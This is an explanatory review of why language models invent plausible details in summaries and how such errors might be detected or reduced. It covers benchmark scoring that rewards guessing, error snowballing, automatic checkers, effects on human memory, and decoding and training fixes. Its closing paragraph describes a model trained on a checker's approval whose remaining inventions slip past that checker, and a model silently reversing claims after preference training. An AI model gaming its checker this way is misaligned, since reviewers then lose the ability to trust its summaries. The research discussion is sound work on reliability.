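In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers put models in the position of a student taking an exam, who gets no marks for a blank answer but may get some for a guess. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Any guess that could be right therefore has a higher average score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit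 for admitting ignorance.

If a scoring rule gives t points for "I don't know", guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, put such rules into the prompt for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four models declined more often as the stated reward for declining rose, so some of their guessing was a response to the apparent rules.

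The same paper shows how a benchmark can discourage a useful fix. The researchers had each model answer a question twice and withhold its answer if the two disagreed. With GPT-5, this reduced correct answers from 49% to 42%. The published scores imply that wrong answers fell much further, from about 44% to 14%. A leaderboard that counted only correct answers would have ranked the version that withheld answers lower.

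These experiments don't establish that such scoring taught the models to guess. Showing that would require training two copies of a model that differed only in the reward. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the more modest claim that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training on human preferences adds to the problem, because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

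The exam comparison fits some summaries better than others. A model that isn't asked about injuries can leave them out without admitting that it doesn't know about them, but when a request asks how many people were hurt, leaving them out looks like a failure. A grader who rewards coverage but doesn't check for invented details would also encourage the model to guess expected events, since those are the most likely to earn a point.

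Kalai and colleagues also proved that a model can make errors even if its training text contains none. Their simplest case covers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has learned to match the data should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This result explains an invented birthday better than it explains an invented power cut, because the power cut follows a pattern.

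A model can also learn to add power cuts to summaries by matching its training data. Suppose journalists mention a power cut in 30% of their storm summaries, even when the article being summarized doesn't. A model that imitates them well will mention power cuts about as often, sometimes for a town that never lost power.

### One mistake leads to another

Once a model has written a false statement, that statement becomes part of the input for every later word. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed that ChatGPT and GPT-4, both since retired, would invent facts to support a wrong answer. In one of their three tests, the prompt listed 12 flights between 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights connected two of them. The correct answer was always no. The models usually answered yes or no in their first word, and after a wrong "yes"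 they described a route using flights that weren't on the list.

In a new session, the researchers asked the models about the false claims one at a time. Across the three tests, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 recognized 87%. In the flight test, the prompt included the list of flights both times, which makes this test the closest to summarizing. Asking the models to reason before answering reduced errors considerably, so committing to an answer early caused at least some of them.

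A summary could go wrong in the same way. If its first sentence says that the storm cut the power in all ten towns, when Easthaven never lost power, a later sentence may describe crews restoring electricity in Easthaven to match the first.

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested this explanation by editing the first mistake. They took 111 wrong answers from three models, replaced the first wrong fact in each with the right one, and had the models continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, so the improvement didn't depend on the replacement being true. When asked directly, the models answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly, so they were not failing to use information they had, as GPT-4 apparently was in the flight test. Summarizing is more like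 the flight test, because the model has the documents to check against.

In other experiments, researchers planted the errors themselves. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models became less accurate on later steps of a long task as researchers put more mistakes into the record of their earlier steps. This happened with larger models too. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a wrong draft solution to an arithmetic puzzle. Even when GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged the draft wrong, it did much worse than without the draft, while the Nemotron models partly recovered in such cases and sometimes did better.

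Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that the effect grew with model size when models wrote long answers from their own knowledge. A claim that followed a false one was 1.08 times as likely to be false in the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 times as likely in the 8B model. Larger models still made fewer mistakes overall, though their mistakes were more likely to come in runs, so the paper's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is misleading. On one of its benchmarks, the share of supported claims rose from 37% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% in the largest.

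Chakrabarti also intervened after the first false claim. A stronger model scored the possible next tokens, and the software made tokens less likely to be chosen if there was unusual disagreement about them between the two models. Later false claims fell by 35–74% across six models. Some of this improvement may have come from the stronger model's knowledge, so the result doesn't show how much the first mistake alone contributed to the later ones.

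In longer projects, the evidence that early errors cause later ones is only correlational. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traced errors through the work of AI research agents. For systems from Google and OpenAI, over 57% of the errors it identified as leading to others occurred in the first third of the work. It inferred these links from the content of the claims and did not test whether removing early errors made later ones disappear.

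### The end of a long summary

Errors may also be more common toward the end of a summary. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on summarizing Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, also summarized scientific preprints, medical papers and government reports. Short summaries were meant to be 100–200 words, and long ones up to about 30% of the article's length. A program broke each sentence into facts and scored how well the source supported them.

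The researchers divided each summary into five equal parts and compared the last part with the average of the first four. The table shows the drop, in points out of 100, averaged here over the eight article lengths.

| Model | Drop in short summaries | Drop in long summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.8 | 0.7 |

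(The paper prints the same long-summary scores for Llama in one place and GPT-4o mini in another, so one label must be wrong. The two averages are so close that it hardly matters.)

All four models are now outdated, but the drop is fairly consistent. Llama's summaries got worse at the end in all four kinds of document. Human-written summaries of news articles got worse in the middle and then improved, so the drop at the end isn't simply a feature of summaries.

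The cause is less certain. Yang and colleagues suggest that models rely more on their own text and less on the source as the summary goes on. They compared attention weights, which indicate how strongly a model draws on each earlier part of its input. Llama's weights were nearly four times as high for the last sentence of the summary as for the first or middle one, while Mistral's were similar for all three. This fits the theory, since Mistral's long summaries hardly got worse at the end.

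But it is a correlation across two models, and attention weights can be misleading. Xu and Durrett found that other measures were better at identifying which parts of an article a word depended on. The short summaries are also a problem for the theory. If the source gradually lost influence, the drop should be much smaller in short summaries, but GPT-4o mini's drop was slightly larger in them, and Mistral's appeared only in them.

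Two attempted remedies give mixed evidence about the cause. Summarizing the article in batches and merging the results cut Llama's drop from 10.3 points to 2.0. Context-aware decoding, which gives the source more weight in choosing each word, improved most of the summary but left the last fifth unchanged. If the source's weak influence were the whole problem, this decoding method should have improved that part too. The researchers did not classify the late errors, so the added material could have been expected events, garbled facts or padding to reach the requested length.

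### Inside the model

Experiments on models' internal workings come closer to showing why a model's learned knowledge sometimes overrides the source. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. Some attention heads, the parts of a model that retrieve earlier words, may fail to retain information from the source, or the feed-forward layers, which store much of the model's factual knowledge, may overwrite that information with a learned fact.

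Studies disagree on how often either happens. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, says that models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned. In *Three Regimes*, four of the five models followed such text at least 94% of the time when it was their only source and nothing had first prompted them to recall what they knew. Differences in the supplied text may explain the disagreement, since models follow a fluent false passage more readily than one with a name crudely swapped in. Most early studies also counted only the final answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that final answers don't show which parts of the text influenced the model.

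Sadi and colleagues varied the retrieval mechanism by comparing five pairs of small models trained on the same text. In each pair, the Pythia model used attention, while the Mamba model kept a compressed running record of what it had read. The researchers gave the models a passage containing a false statement, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and told them to answer only from that passage, so the faithful response was to repeat the falsehood.

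| Largest pair | Gave the text's answer, 9 lines | Gave the text's answer, 31 lines | Gave the learned answer, 31 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 99.7% | 95.5% | 4.2% |
| Mamba 2.8B | 93.7% | 76.3% | 21.6% |

Mamba could usually retrieve planted facts that it had not learned in training, so its errors did not come simply from failing to read the relevant line. As the text got longer, its answers reverted to what it had learned. This agrees with the earlier experiment, in which hybrid models counted far more absent theme words as present when only their recurrent memory worked. The paired models also differ in some other ways, but the results are still strong evidence that exact retrieval helps keep a model's expectations from overriding the text.

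A model also has to determine whether it has enough information to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which newer models have replaced. By default, internal features lead the model to decline. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, the basketball player, activates other features that suppress the refusal. The model normally declined to say what sport an invented person called Michael Batkin played. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, its answer was consistently chess.

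This is an intervention inside the model, so it is better evidence of cause than attention weights. But it concerns people's names, not gaps in a set of documents. A well-known company's name in a fire report might suppress the model's caution about injuries in the same way, but the experiment did not test that.

The knowledge a model uses may also depend on how someone prompts it. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) found that a model can use different parameters to recall the same fact in different tasks. This complicates the factory-fire test, which begins with a question to the model about how likely injuries are, because the model's answer may not match the expectation that influences its summary.

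### Why human memory is a different case

Bartlett's volunteers worked from memory, while a summarizing model still has its sources, so the same kind of error can have a different cause. In the flight test, GPT-4 could usually recognize its mistake by checking the list, which a person who has forgotten the list cannot do. Adding evidence to the input may not prevent such an error if the model has already committed to an answer.

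Mamba is closer to the human case because it keeps only a compressed record of what it has read. The same is true of any system that discards its sources, such as a model that merges batch summaries or an agent that continues from a summary of its own history.

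## How can these errors be caught or prevented?

The surest way to catch an expectation-driven confabulation is to compare each claim in a summary with the sources, because these errors usually look reasonable on their own. Automatic checkers can do much of this checking, though the best one in a recent test on long documents still misjudged about one summary in six. Asking a model the same question several times exposes random inventions but not the errors it makes every time. People who review a summary from memory may later remember its mistakes as facts. Developers and editors can also prevent some errors by changing how a model writes or how they train it, but most evidence on how well this works comes from models that have since been replaced.

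### Checking one claim at a time

A claim-by-claim check splits the summary into separate statements and looks for support for each in the sources. For example, a summary might say, "The storm reached Easthaven at midnight and cut off its electricity," when the report from Easthaven supports the first half but doesn't mention electricity. A checker that judged the whole sentence at once might pass it because much of it matches the report.

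Rejecting the power cut also takes more work than confirming the time. One line of one report is enough to confirm the time, but to reject the power cut, the checker has to search every report that might mention it, find nothing, and decide whether "residents lit candles" would count. Expectation makes that decision harder, since anyone who already believes the power failed will readily take candles as proof.

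An ordinary word search is a good first step for checking a few serious events. An editor who finds looting in a summary of 300 hurricane reports can search them for "loot", "stole" and "robbed" in seconds, and expectations about hurricanes won't affect the results. The search will miss unusual wording. It will also find "police saw no looting", so a person still has to read the matches.

These checks catch additions but not omissions. To find out whether a summary has dropped a surprising event, the checker has to list the facts in the reports and look for each one in the summary. *COVERAGE-TRACE* automates this. But a summary is supposed to omit most facts, so somebody still has to decide which omissions matter.

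### How accurate are automatic checkers?

*LongNovel* tests checkers on summaries of long passages from Chinese and English novels. Half of its 600 test summaries are faithful, and the other half contain errors of eight types, including wrong names, wrong causes and invented events. Each checker reads the passage and the summary, gives a consistency score and explains it. A score below 3 out of 5 counts as a warning.

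The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of faulty summaries a checker caught and the percentage of faithful ones it passed. Guessing would score 50%.

| Checker | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
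| Qwen3 8B | 56.8% | 60.8% | 53.3% | 48.0% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 50.0% | 39.2% | 42.0% | 31.0% |

MiniCheck, a small model built to check claims against documents, did no better than guessing even on the shortest passages. A checker can score below 50% because an answer without a valid score counts as wrong. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have since been replaced, so today's best checkers may do better. The differences between the leading models are also uncertain, because each of the two longest lengths had only 100 summaries. At 64,000 tokens, the 95% interval for DeepSeek V4 Flash is 76% to 90%.

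DeepSeek's published scores imply that it caught about 83% of the faulty summaries and passed about 83% of the faithful ones. A checker with those rates is less useful when most summaries are faithful. If 100 of 1,000 summaries contained an error, it would flag 83 of them along with 153 of the 900 faithful ones, so about 65% of its warnings would be false alarms.

In some of the false alarms in *LongNovel*, checkers flagged a faithful sentence and then offered a correction identical to it. They also wrongly flagged paraphrases, omissions of minor details, and general descriptions that fairly summarized several specific actions.

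The benchmark doesn't show how well checkers catch the plausible inventions that matter most here. It scores verdicts on whole summaries, so a checker gets credit for flagging a faulty summary even if it flagged the wrong sentence. Many of the errors were also inserted deliberately using models, sometimes three types in one summary, and three errors are easier to notice than one. Accuracy on a single plausible invention is probably lower. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*, detectors did much worse on false answers written by people than on a standard benchmark.

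Checking a summary in smaller pieces doesn't always help. In one *LongNovel* experiment, software split each summary into short segments, found the most similar part of the novel for each, and accepted the summary only if every segment passed. GPT-5.2 improved slightly, from 81% to 83% at 64,000 tokens. The older DeepSeek V3 fell from 68% to 51%, almost the same as guessing.

The likely reason is that small error rates add up. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of sound claims, the chance that it flags at least one claim in a faithful summary of 20 is

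1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

A false alarm does less harm if the editor can see which claim triggered it, because dismissing it then takes only a minute. A warning about the summary as a whole would force the editor to recheck all 20 claims.

Searching for the most similar passage can also mislead a checker when the reported event never happened. Software looking for support for a power cut in Easthaven may retrieve a paragraph about one in the next town, and a careless checker could accept it.

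Using several checkers did not measurably improve results. A majority vote of DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 83% at 64,000 tokens and 82% at 100,000, no better than DeepSeek V4 Flash alone. Asking a checker to reason step by step first raised Claude's score at 100,000 tokens from 67% to 75% but lowered DeepSeek V3's from 67% to 61%. These results don't rule out either method, but an editor would need to test it with the checkers they plan to use.

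### Asking the model several times

Checking for disagreement is cheaper because it doesn't require a search through the sources. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, introduced a way to measure it. The software asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and groups the answers by meaning, so that "at midnight" and "at 12 a.m." count as the same answer. In its simplest form, with pᵢ as the share of answers in group i, the semantic entropy is

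H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

H is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they spread over more groups.

To apply this to a summary, software could turn a claim into a question, such as "How many people did the fire injure?" Suppose that in ten answers, "the reports don't mention injuries" appears four times, "two people" three times and "five people" three times. Then H is about 1.57, a clear warning. If all ten answers are "two people", H is zero and there is no warning, even if no report mentions injuries.

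*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends comparing several of a model's answers as a safety check for medical systems, partly because this requires no retraining, and treats agreement as a sign that an answer is more trustworthy. That is reasonable for random inventions, which a model seldom repeats, but much less so for invented details that the sources make seem likely. Suppose a set of storm reports leads a model to include a power cut in Easthaven in 95% of its answers, though Easthaven had none. Five independent answers would all include the power cut about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

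Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect only arbitrary errors, so missing other kinds isn't a flaw in their work. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* argues more broadly that a model can produce a confident, low-entropy explanation that is still invalid.

Kalai and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how many errors a consistency check might miss. After they withheld answers that differed between two attempts, GPT-5 still got about 14% of the questions wrong because it had made the same mistake both times. The questions tested general knowledge, though, and a model summarizing suggestive reports could repeat its mistakes more or less often.

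A better test for expectation would change the sources instead of the random choices. The software could run the question "Did Easthaven lose power?" through the model, first with the Easthaven report in the input and then without it. If the model's confidence is the same both times, the report probably contributed nothing to the answer. The editor could then look for another report that mentions the power cut and delete the claim if there isn't one. This takes at least two runs for every claim.

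### What happens when people do the checking

Human reviewers are the usual last safeguard, but a wrong summary can change what they remember. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) studied the errors in AI summaries and their effect on readers.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a study that began with two 25-second animated clips in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. The clips were nearly identical, except that one had a stop sign and the other a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarized each clip five times, for a total of 20 summaries. The prompt asked for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words, without speculation.

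Each of the 20 summaries contained between 7 and 21 errors. On average, they left out 51.6% of the central details, and 19 failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Twelve added things that weren't in the clip, such as extra vehicles, extra people or erratic driving.

Expectation could explain some of this. Most clips of cars at junctions don't end in a collision, so omitting the collision makes the scene more ordinary. But the models may also have missed a brief moment in the video, and requiring at least 300 words to describe 25 seconds encourages padding. The study used one prompt and one simple event, so it doesn't provide a general error rate for video summaries, and it is even weaker evidence about summaries of documents.

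In the second part, people watched one of the clips and returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary and then take a 12-question memory test with two choices per question. The key question was whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. The researchers had edited the misleading summaries to name the wrong sign. After attention checks, 328 people remained.

Among people who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. The odds of a correct answer were about six times as high in the first group. The difference is 38.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 29 to 48 points if the groups were about equal in size. People remembered other things well. For example, 96.6% correctly recalled whether the scene took place by day or night.

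The 44.8% is too close to 50% to show that most readers adopted the wrong sign. It is also unclear how much of the gap between 44.8% and 83.6% was harm from the inaccurate summary. An accurate summary probably reminded some people of a sign they had forgotten, which would raise the 83.6%. A group that read no summary would separate the two effects. Some people may also have had no memory of the sign and sensibly relied on the summary, so their answers would be wrong even though the summary hadn't replaced a memory.

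The experiment closely follows one from 1978 by the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns, who showed people slides of a car accident and later misled some of them about the sign. The misleading information impaired memory more when people received it just before the memory test than when they received it just after the event. Sim and colleagues' participants read the summary right before the test, so the effect might be smaller for someone who reads a summary soon after the event and answers questions much later.

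*Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that readers were equally susceptible to a summary's errors whether they were told an AI or a person had written it. Readers who trusted AI less or were more familiar with it were just as susceptible.

In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report about it. According to their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), errors in such a report can distort people's memory of the incident and their view of it. The researchers tested two safeguards, including having people actively review the report, and both gave only partial protection. But in another experiment,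 described by PsyPost, people who read a misleading summary had only slightly more false memories than the control group, and the difference could have been due to chance. A chatbot that misled people in conversation had a much stronger effect.

Human review can still be useful. Sim and colleagues' participants couldn't watch the clip again, but an editor can usually open the reports. Some wartime rumors likewise became more accurate because soldiers could check what they heard with a good source. The risk is greatest when a reviewer reads the summary a day after the reports and approves it because it matches what they seem to remember. Reviewers could instead write down the main facts from the reports before reading the summary, though they would lose much of the time the summary was meant to save.

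### Quoting first and citing every claim

Changing how a model writes can make errors less likely and easier to check. For example, the model can first copy the passages it will use, word for word, and then write the summary from them. Software can confirm with an exact search that each quotation is in the reports, without needing a second model to judge. To include a power cut in Easthaven, the model would have to quote a passage that supports it, and the reports contain no such passage.

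Searching the sources for a quotation's exact words would not catch a real quotation that is irrelevant to the claim, or one cut short in a way that reverses its meaning. For example, the model might copy "The storm reached Easthaven at midnight" and then write that the town lost power at midnight. It might also shorten "The mayor denied that the storm had cut the power" to "the storm had cut the power".

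The closest measured result comes from Ou and Lapata's check of one novel. Adding key sentences to the batch summaries made more of the claims correct, but using the key sentences alone did worse than ordinary merging. A program picked the sentences, which isn't quite the same as a model choosing its own quotations. Still, the result suggests that a few extracted passages can leave out too much context, making a model more likely to guess.

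A second approach is to have the model cite a report after every claim. This mainly saves the reviewer time, because checking 20 claims against 300 reports could take 6,000 comparisons, while checking each claim against the report it cites takes 20. A sentence claiming that all ten harbors flooded would need ten citations, so a reviewer could easily see if one were missing.

Models often get citations wrong. According to VICE, a study released in October 2025 found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers that ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity gave about the news. It found major accuracy problems, including invented details, in 20%. A citation therefore shows readers where to check a claim, but those who take it as proof may trust a false claim more than they would have without it.

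### Keeping doubts and names

Quotations and citations won't help much if the summary presents one person's guess as a fact. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined news summaries from the AI features in three web browsers and found that the most common mistakes were about who said what. These misattributions made up 57.9% of the sentences that contradicted the article and 27.8% of those that the article couldn't confirm. They often arose when a summary combined two people's statements. If one councilor calls a budget too high and another calls it badly planned, the summary may attribute both complaints to both councilors.

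The same study found made-up claims in only 9 of 90 summaries. The "made-up" category covered claims the article neither stated nor implied, so a likely guess, such as a power cut after a storm, could easily have fallen into another category. The 10% figure may therefore undercount expectation-driven confabulations.

An editor could preserve hedges and attributions by asking for a table with columns for the claim, the speaker, the degree of certainty and the report. An empty cell in the speaker column is easier to notice than a missing "the councilman argued" in prose. The prose summary could then be written from the table. This would be most useful for text that another model will summarize, because half the hedges in Ghafouri and Ferrara's library story disappeared at the first step. The table takes up space, and an overcautious model could fill the certainty column with "reportedly" for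 things that nobody doubts.

A general request for accuracy is a poor substitute for specific instructions, since it made most of the models in Peters and Chin-Yee's study overgeneralize more often. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models may have learned the habit from their training texts, since human experts also tend to extend findings from Western samples to everybody. If so, the broad claim is the expected one, and a request for accuracy might not rule it out. An instruction such as "keep the past tense and name the group studied" at least identifies the error to avoid.

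### Letting the model report that it found nothing

A form with a line for injuries makes a model more likely to fill it in even when the sources don't mention injuries, so the form should offer "not reported" as an answer. "Nobody was hurt" should be a separate answer, because a model that has only one box for both will eventually confuse them.

Models don't always decline to write a summary when given the option. In Belem and colleagues' experiment, they often wrote one even when no document covered the subtopic, though the results don't show how often they would have done so without the option. Stating a reward for declining may help, as it did in Kalai and colleagues' tests.

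A model that declines too readily will omit information that is in the sources, writing "not reported" even when the third paragraph of the seventh report mentions two burned firefighters. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check also removed some of GPT-5's correct answers, though it removed far more wrong ones. An editor preparing a casualty report would probably accept that tradeoff, but somebody searching for every possible lead might not.

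### Returning to the original documents

When a model summarizes in several stages, giving it the original documents at each stage lets it correct earlier mistakes and keeps the summary from drifting all the way to what the model expects.

Returning 300 original reports that average 500 tokens adds 150,000 tokens to every stage that includes them. Some models also invent far more at that length, as Roig found with GLM 4.6, so returning all the originals could add the kind of false claims it is meant to prevent. Returning only the reports that each claim cites takes fewer tokens. Before the final merge of the hurricane summaries, for example, the software could retrieve the report cited for looting and check whether it mentions any. That removes the false claim but keeps true events that appear in only one batch, which a rule requiring two batches would delete.

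Retrieving the original reports depends on the earlier summaries having citations, and it can only help with claims that survived. If the first batch summary left out the broken prison wall, no later stage will cite the report about it. Recovering lost events requires rereading the original reports.

### Giving the source more weight

The methods so far work with any chatbot. Context-aware decoding works inside the software that picks each token, so it requires access to the model's probabilities. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice for every token, once with the source in the input and once without it. They then combine the two scores for each possible token:

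new score = (1 + α) × score with the source − α × score without the source

A score here is the number that the model converts into a probability, and α controls the strength of the correction. At α = 0, the model writes as usual. In terms of probabilities, the formula is

new P ∝ P(with source) × [P(with source) / P(without source)]^α

so a token gains if the source made it more likely and loses if the source made it less likely.

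The example in the table is an invented version of Allport and Postman's Red Cross truck, in which the source describes a truck full of explosives. For simplicity, each phrase counts as a single token, and α is 0.5, the value Shi and colleagues chose for summaries.

| Next words | With the source | Without the source | New weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medical supplies | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 × √(0.50/0.70) ≈ 0.42 | 27% |
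| explosives | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 × √(0.40/0.05) ≈ 1.13 | 73% |

Between the two options, ordinary decoding would give "medical supplies" a 56% probability and "explosives" 44%. The source had made "explosives" eight times as likely as before, and the correction uses that increase to make "explosives" clearly the more likely choice.

In one example from Shi and colleagues, a model summarized an obituary of the Irish actor Lally. With ordinary decoding, the summary said that "Pat Lally" had died "aged 82", but the article contained neither the first name nor the age. Obituaries normally give an age, so the added age looks like an expected detail. With context-aware decoding, the summary gave no age and mentioned two of Lally's television series, both of which were in the article.

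The next table gives results for four of the eight models they tested. The first results column is an automatic factuality score for one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The second is the percentage of questions the model answered from the source after the researchers replaced the real answer in it with a random name. The third is the percentage for the same kind of question with the source unaltered.

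| Model | Summaries | Altered source | Unaltered source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 47.7 → 66.4 | 9.6 → 37.7 | 23.8 → 34.0 |
| OPT 13B | 47.2 → 64.9 | 18.8 → 36.9 | 29.2 → 32.2 |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 42.2 → 63.3 | 16.1 → 36.8 | 22.8 → 32.1 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 29.8 → 35.0 | 73.0 → 77.1 | 85.5 → 82.5 |

All these models are long out of date. The first three were not trained to follow instructions, and they gained the most. Flan-T5 was, which makes it more like current models, and it gained much less. It also got slightly worse on questions with an unaltered source, possibly because its developers had trained it on those same questions.

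That loss is a mild case of overcorrection, the main risk of the method. In another invented case, the source describes a truck carrying medical supplies and mentions explosives in a nearby warehouse. "Medical supplies" has a probability of 0.80 with the source and 0.70 without it, while "explosives" has 0.15 with it and 0.01 without. Ordinary decoding favors the correct words by 84% to 16%. At α = 0.5 their lead narrows to 60% against 40%, and at α = 1 the method penalizes them so much for being predictable that "explosives" leads by 71% to 29%.

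In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) tried to stop context-aware decoding from making neutral cases worse. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (November 2026) develops another variant, factorized contrastive decoding. A developer choosing among these methods should test them on ordinary events as well as surprising ones, because a method that overcorrects would score well on a test made up only of surprises.

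Context-aware decoding also helps less when the sources don't mention a detail. If no report affects the probability that the model will mention a power cut, that continuation scores the same with and without the reports, so the formula doesn't penalize it. It loses to another continuation only if the reports make that one more likely, as presumably happened with Lally's age.

With many documents, the correction can make these errors more likely. Suppose nine reports describe flooded harbors and the tenth, from Easthaven, doesn't mention its harbor. The nine reports might raise the probability that the model writes that Easthaven's harbor flooded from 0.10 to 0.60. The formula treats that increase as evidence from the source and amplifies it. A possible fix is to remove only the Easthaven report in the second run. The false claim would then be about as likely in both runs, so the formula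 wouldn't amplify it, but the software would have to track which report each sentence is about.

### Training models to resist expectation

Training can change what a model does without extra work for each summary. Gupta and colleagues designed AdvSumm to stop small, irrelevant details, such as a person's name, from changing a summary. The model first converts an article into a long list of numbers, e. The training program then works out which small change to those numbers would most increase the model's error, L, makes the change, and trains the model to produce the correct summary anyway:

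e′ = e + ε × sign(∂L/∂e)

The sign sets the direction each number moves, and ε sets how far. Nothing in the method is specific to nationality, so in principle it could reduce other kinds of expectation too.

The table shows how often each system gave a person the wrong nationality, and its ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words its summaries share with human-written ones.

| System | Wrong nationality, Asian names | Wrong nationality, all names | ROUGE-1 |
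|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 13.41% | 5.61% | 43.45 |
| BART with reworded training articles | 8.69% | 3.96% | 41.91 |
| BART with AdvSumm | 4.42% | 1.76% | 40.02 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.39% | 0.76% | 39.99 |
| Flan-T5 with AdvSumm | 2.33% | 0.72% | 37.86 |

AdvSumm removed more than two thirds of BART's errors and did better than training on extra, reworded copies of the articles. It made almost no difference to Flan-T5, which had few errors to begin with, and both models' summaries lost some overlap with the human summaries. Larger values of ε reduce this overlap much more. In a separate test on politically slanted news, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered Flan-T5's ROUGE-1 score from 41.07 to 14.52.

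Part of the improvement may have come from the model mentioning nationality less often, which leaves fewer chances to get it wrong. That would still help someone who needs to avoid false statements, but it wouldn't show that the model had learned to ignore the name.

AdvSumm didn't remove expectation in general. The researchers include a summary of a Texas church shooting that says the gunman killed two people and wounded "three others", but the article doesn't mention any wounded. Reports of shootings often give the dead and the wounded together, so this is probably the kind of error the training was meant to reduce. The summary also omits that a volunteer guard shot the gunman dead, which is the more unusual part of the story.

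AdvSumm doesn't transfer directly to current chatbots. It makes its changes between the part of the network that reads the article and the part that writes the summary. BART and Flan-T5 have these separate parts, but most recent models don't, and Gupta and colleagues left adapting AdvSumm to such models for future work.

More recent work trains the model that checks summaries instead of the one that writes them. *LongNovel* trained Qwen3 8B on about 5,000 labeled summaries, which raised its accuracy at 100,000 tokens from 48% to 76%, slightly above GPT-5.2's. At 64,000 tokens, the model scored 61% when trained only on summaries that other models had written normally, and 80% when the training data also included deliberately planted errors. An organization could therefore run a small checker on its own computers, although *LongNovel* tested it only on novels.

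Developers could also reward a model for summaries that such a checker approves. But training on approval can backfire. In Zahraei and colleagues' test, Tulu 3 70B silently reversed nearly half of the claims it didn't accept after it had been trained on people's preferences. A model rewarded by a checker would lose points for inventing a stamp-collecting mayor, but not for inventing a power cut that the checker missed. Unless the developers had planted enough plausible errors in the checker's training, the model could invent less overall, but its remaining inventions would be the hardest to notice.
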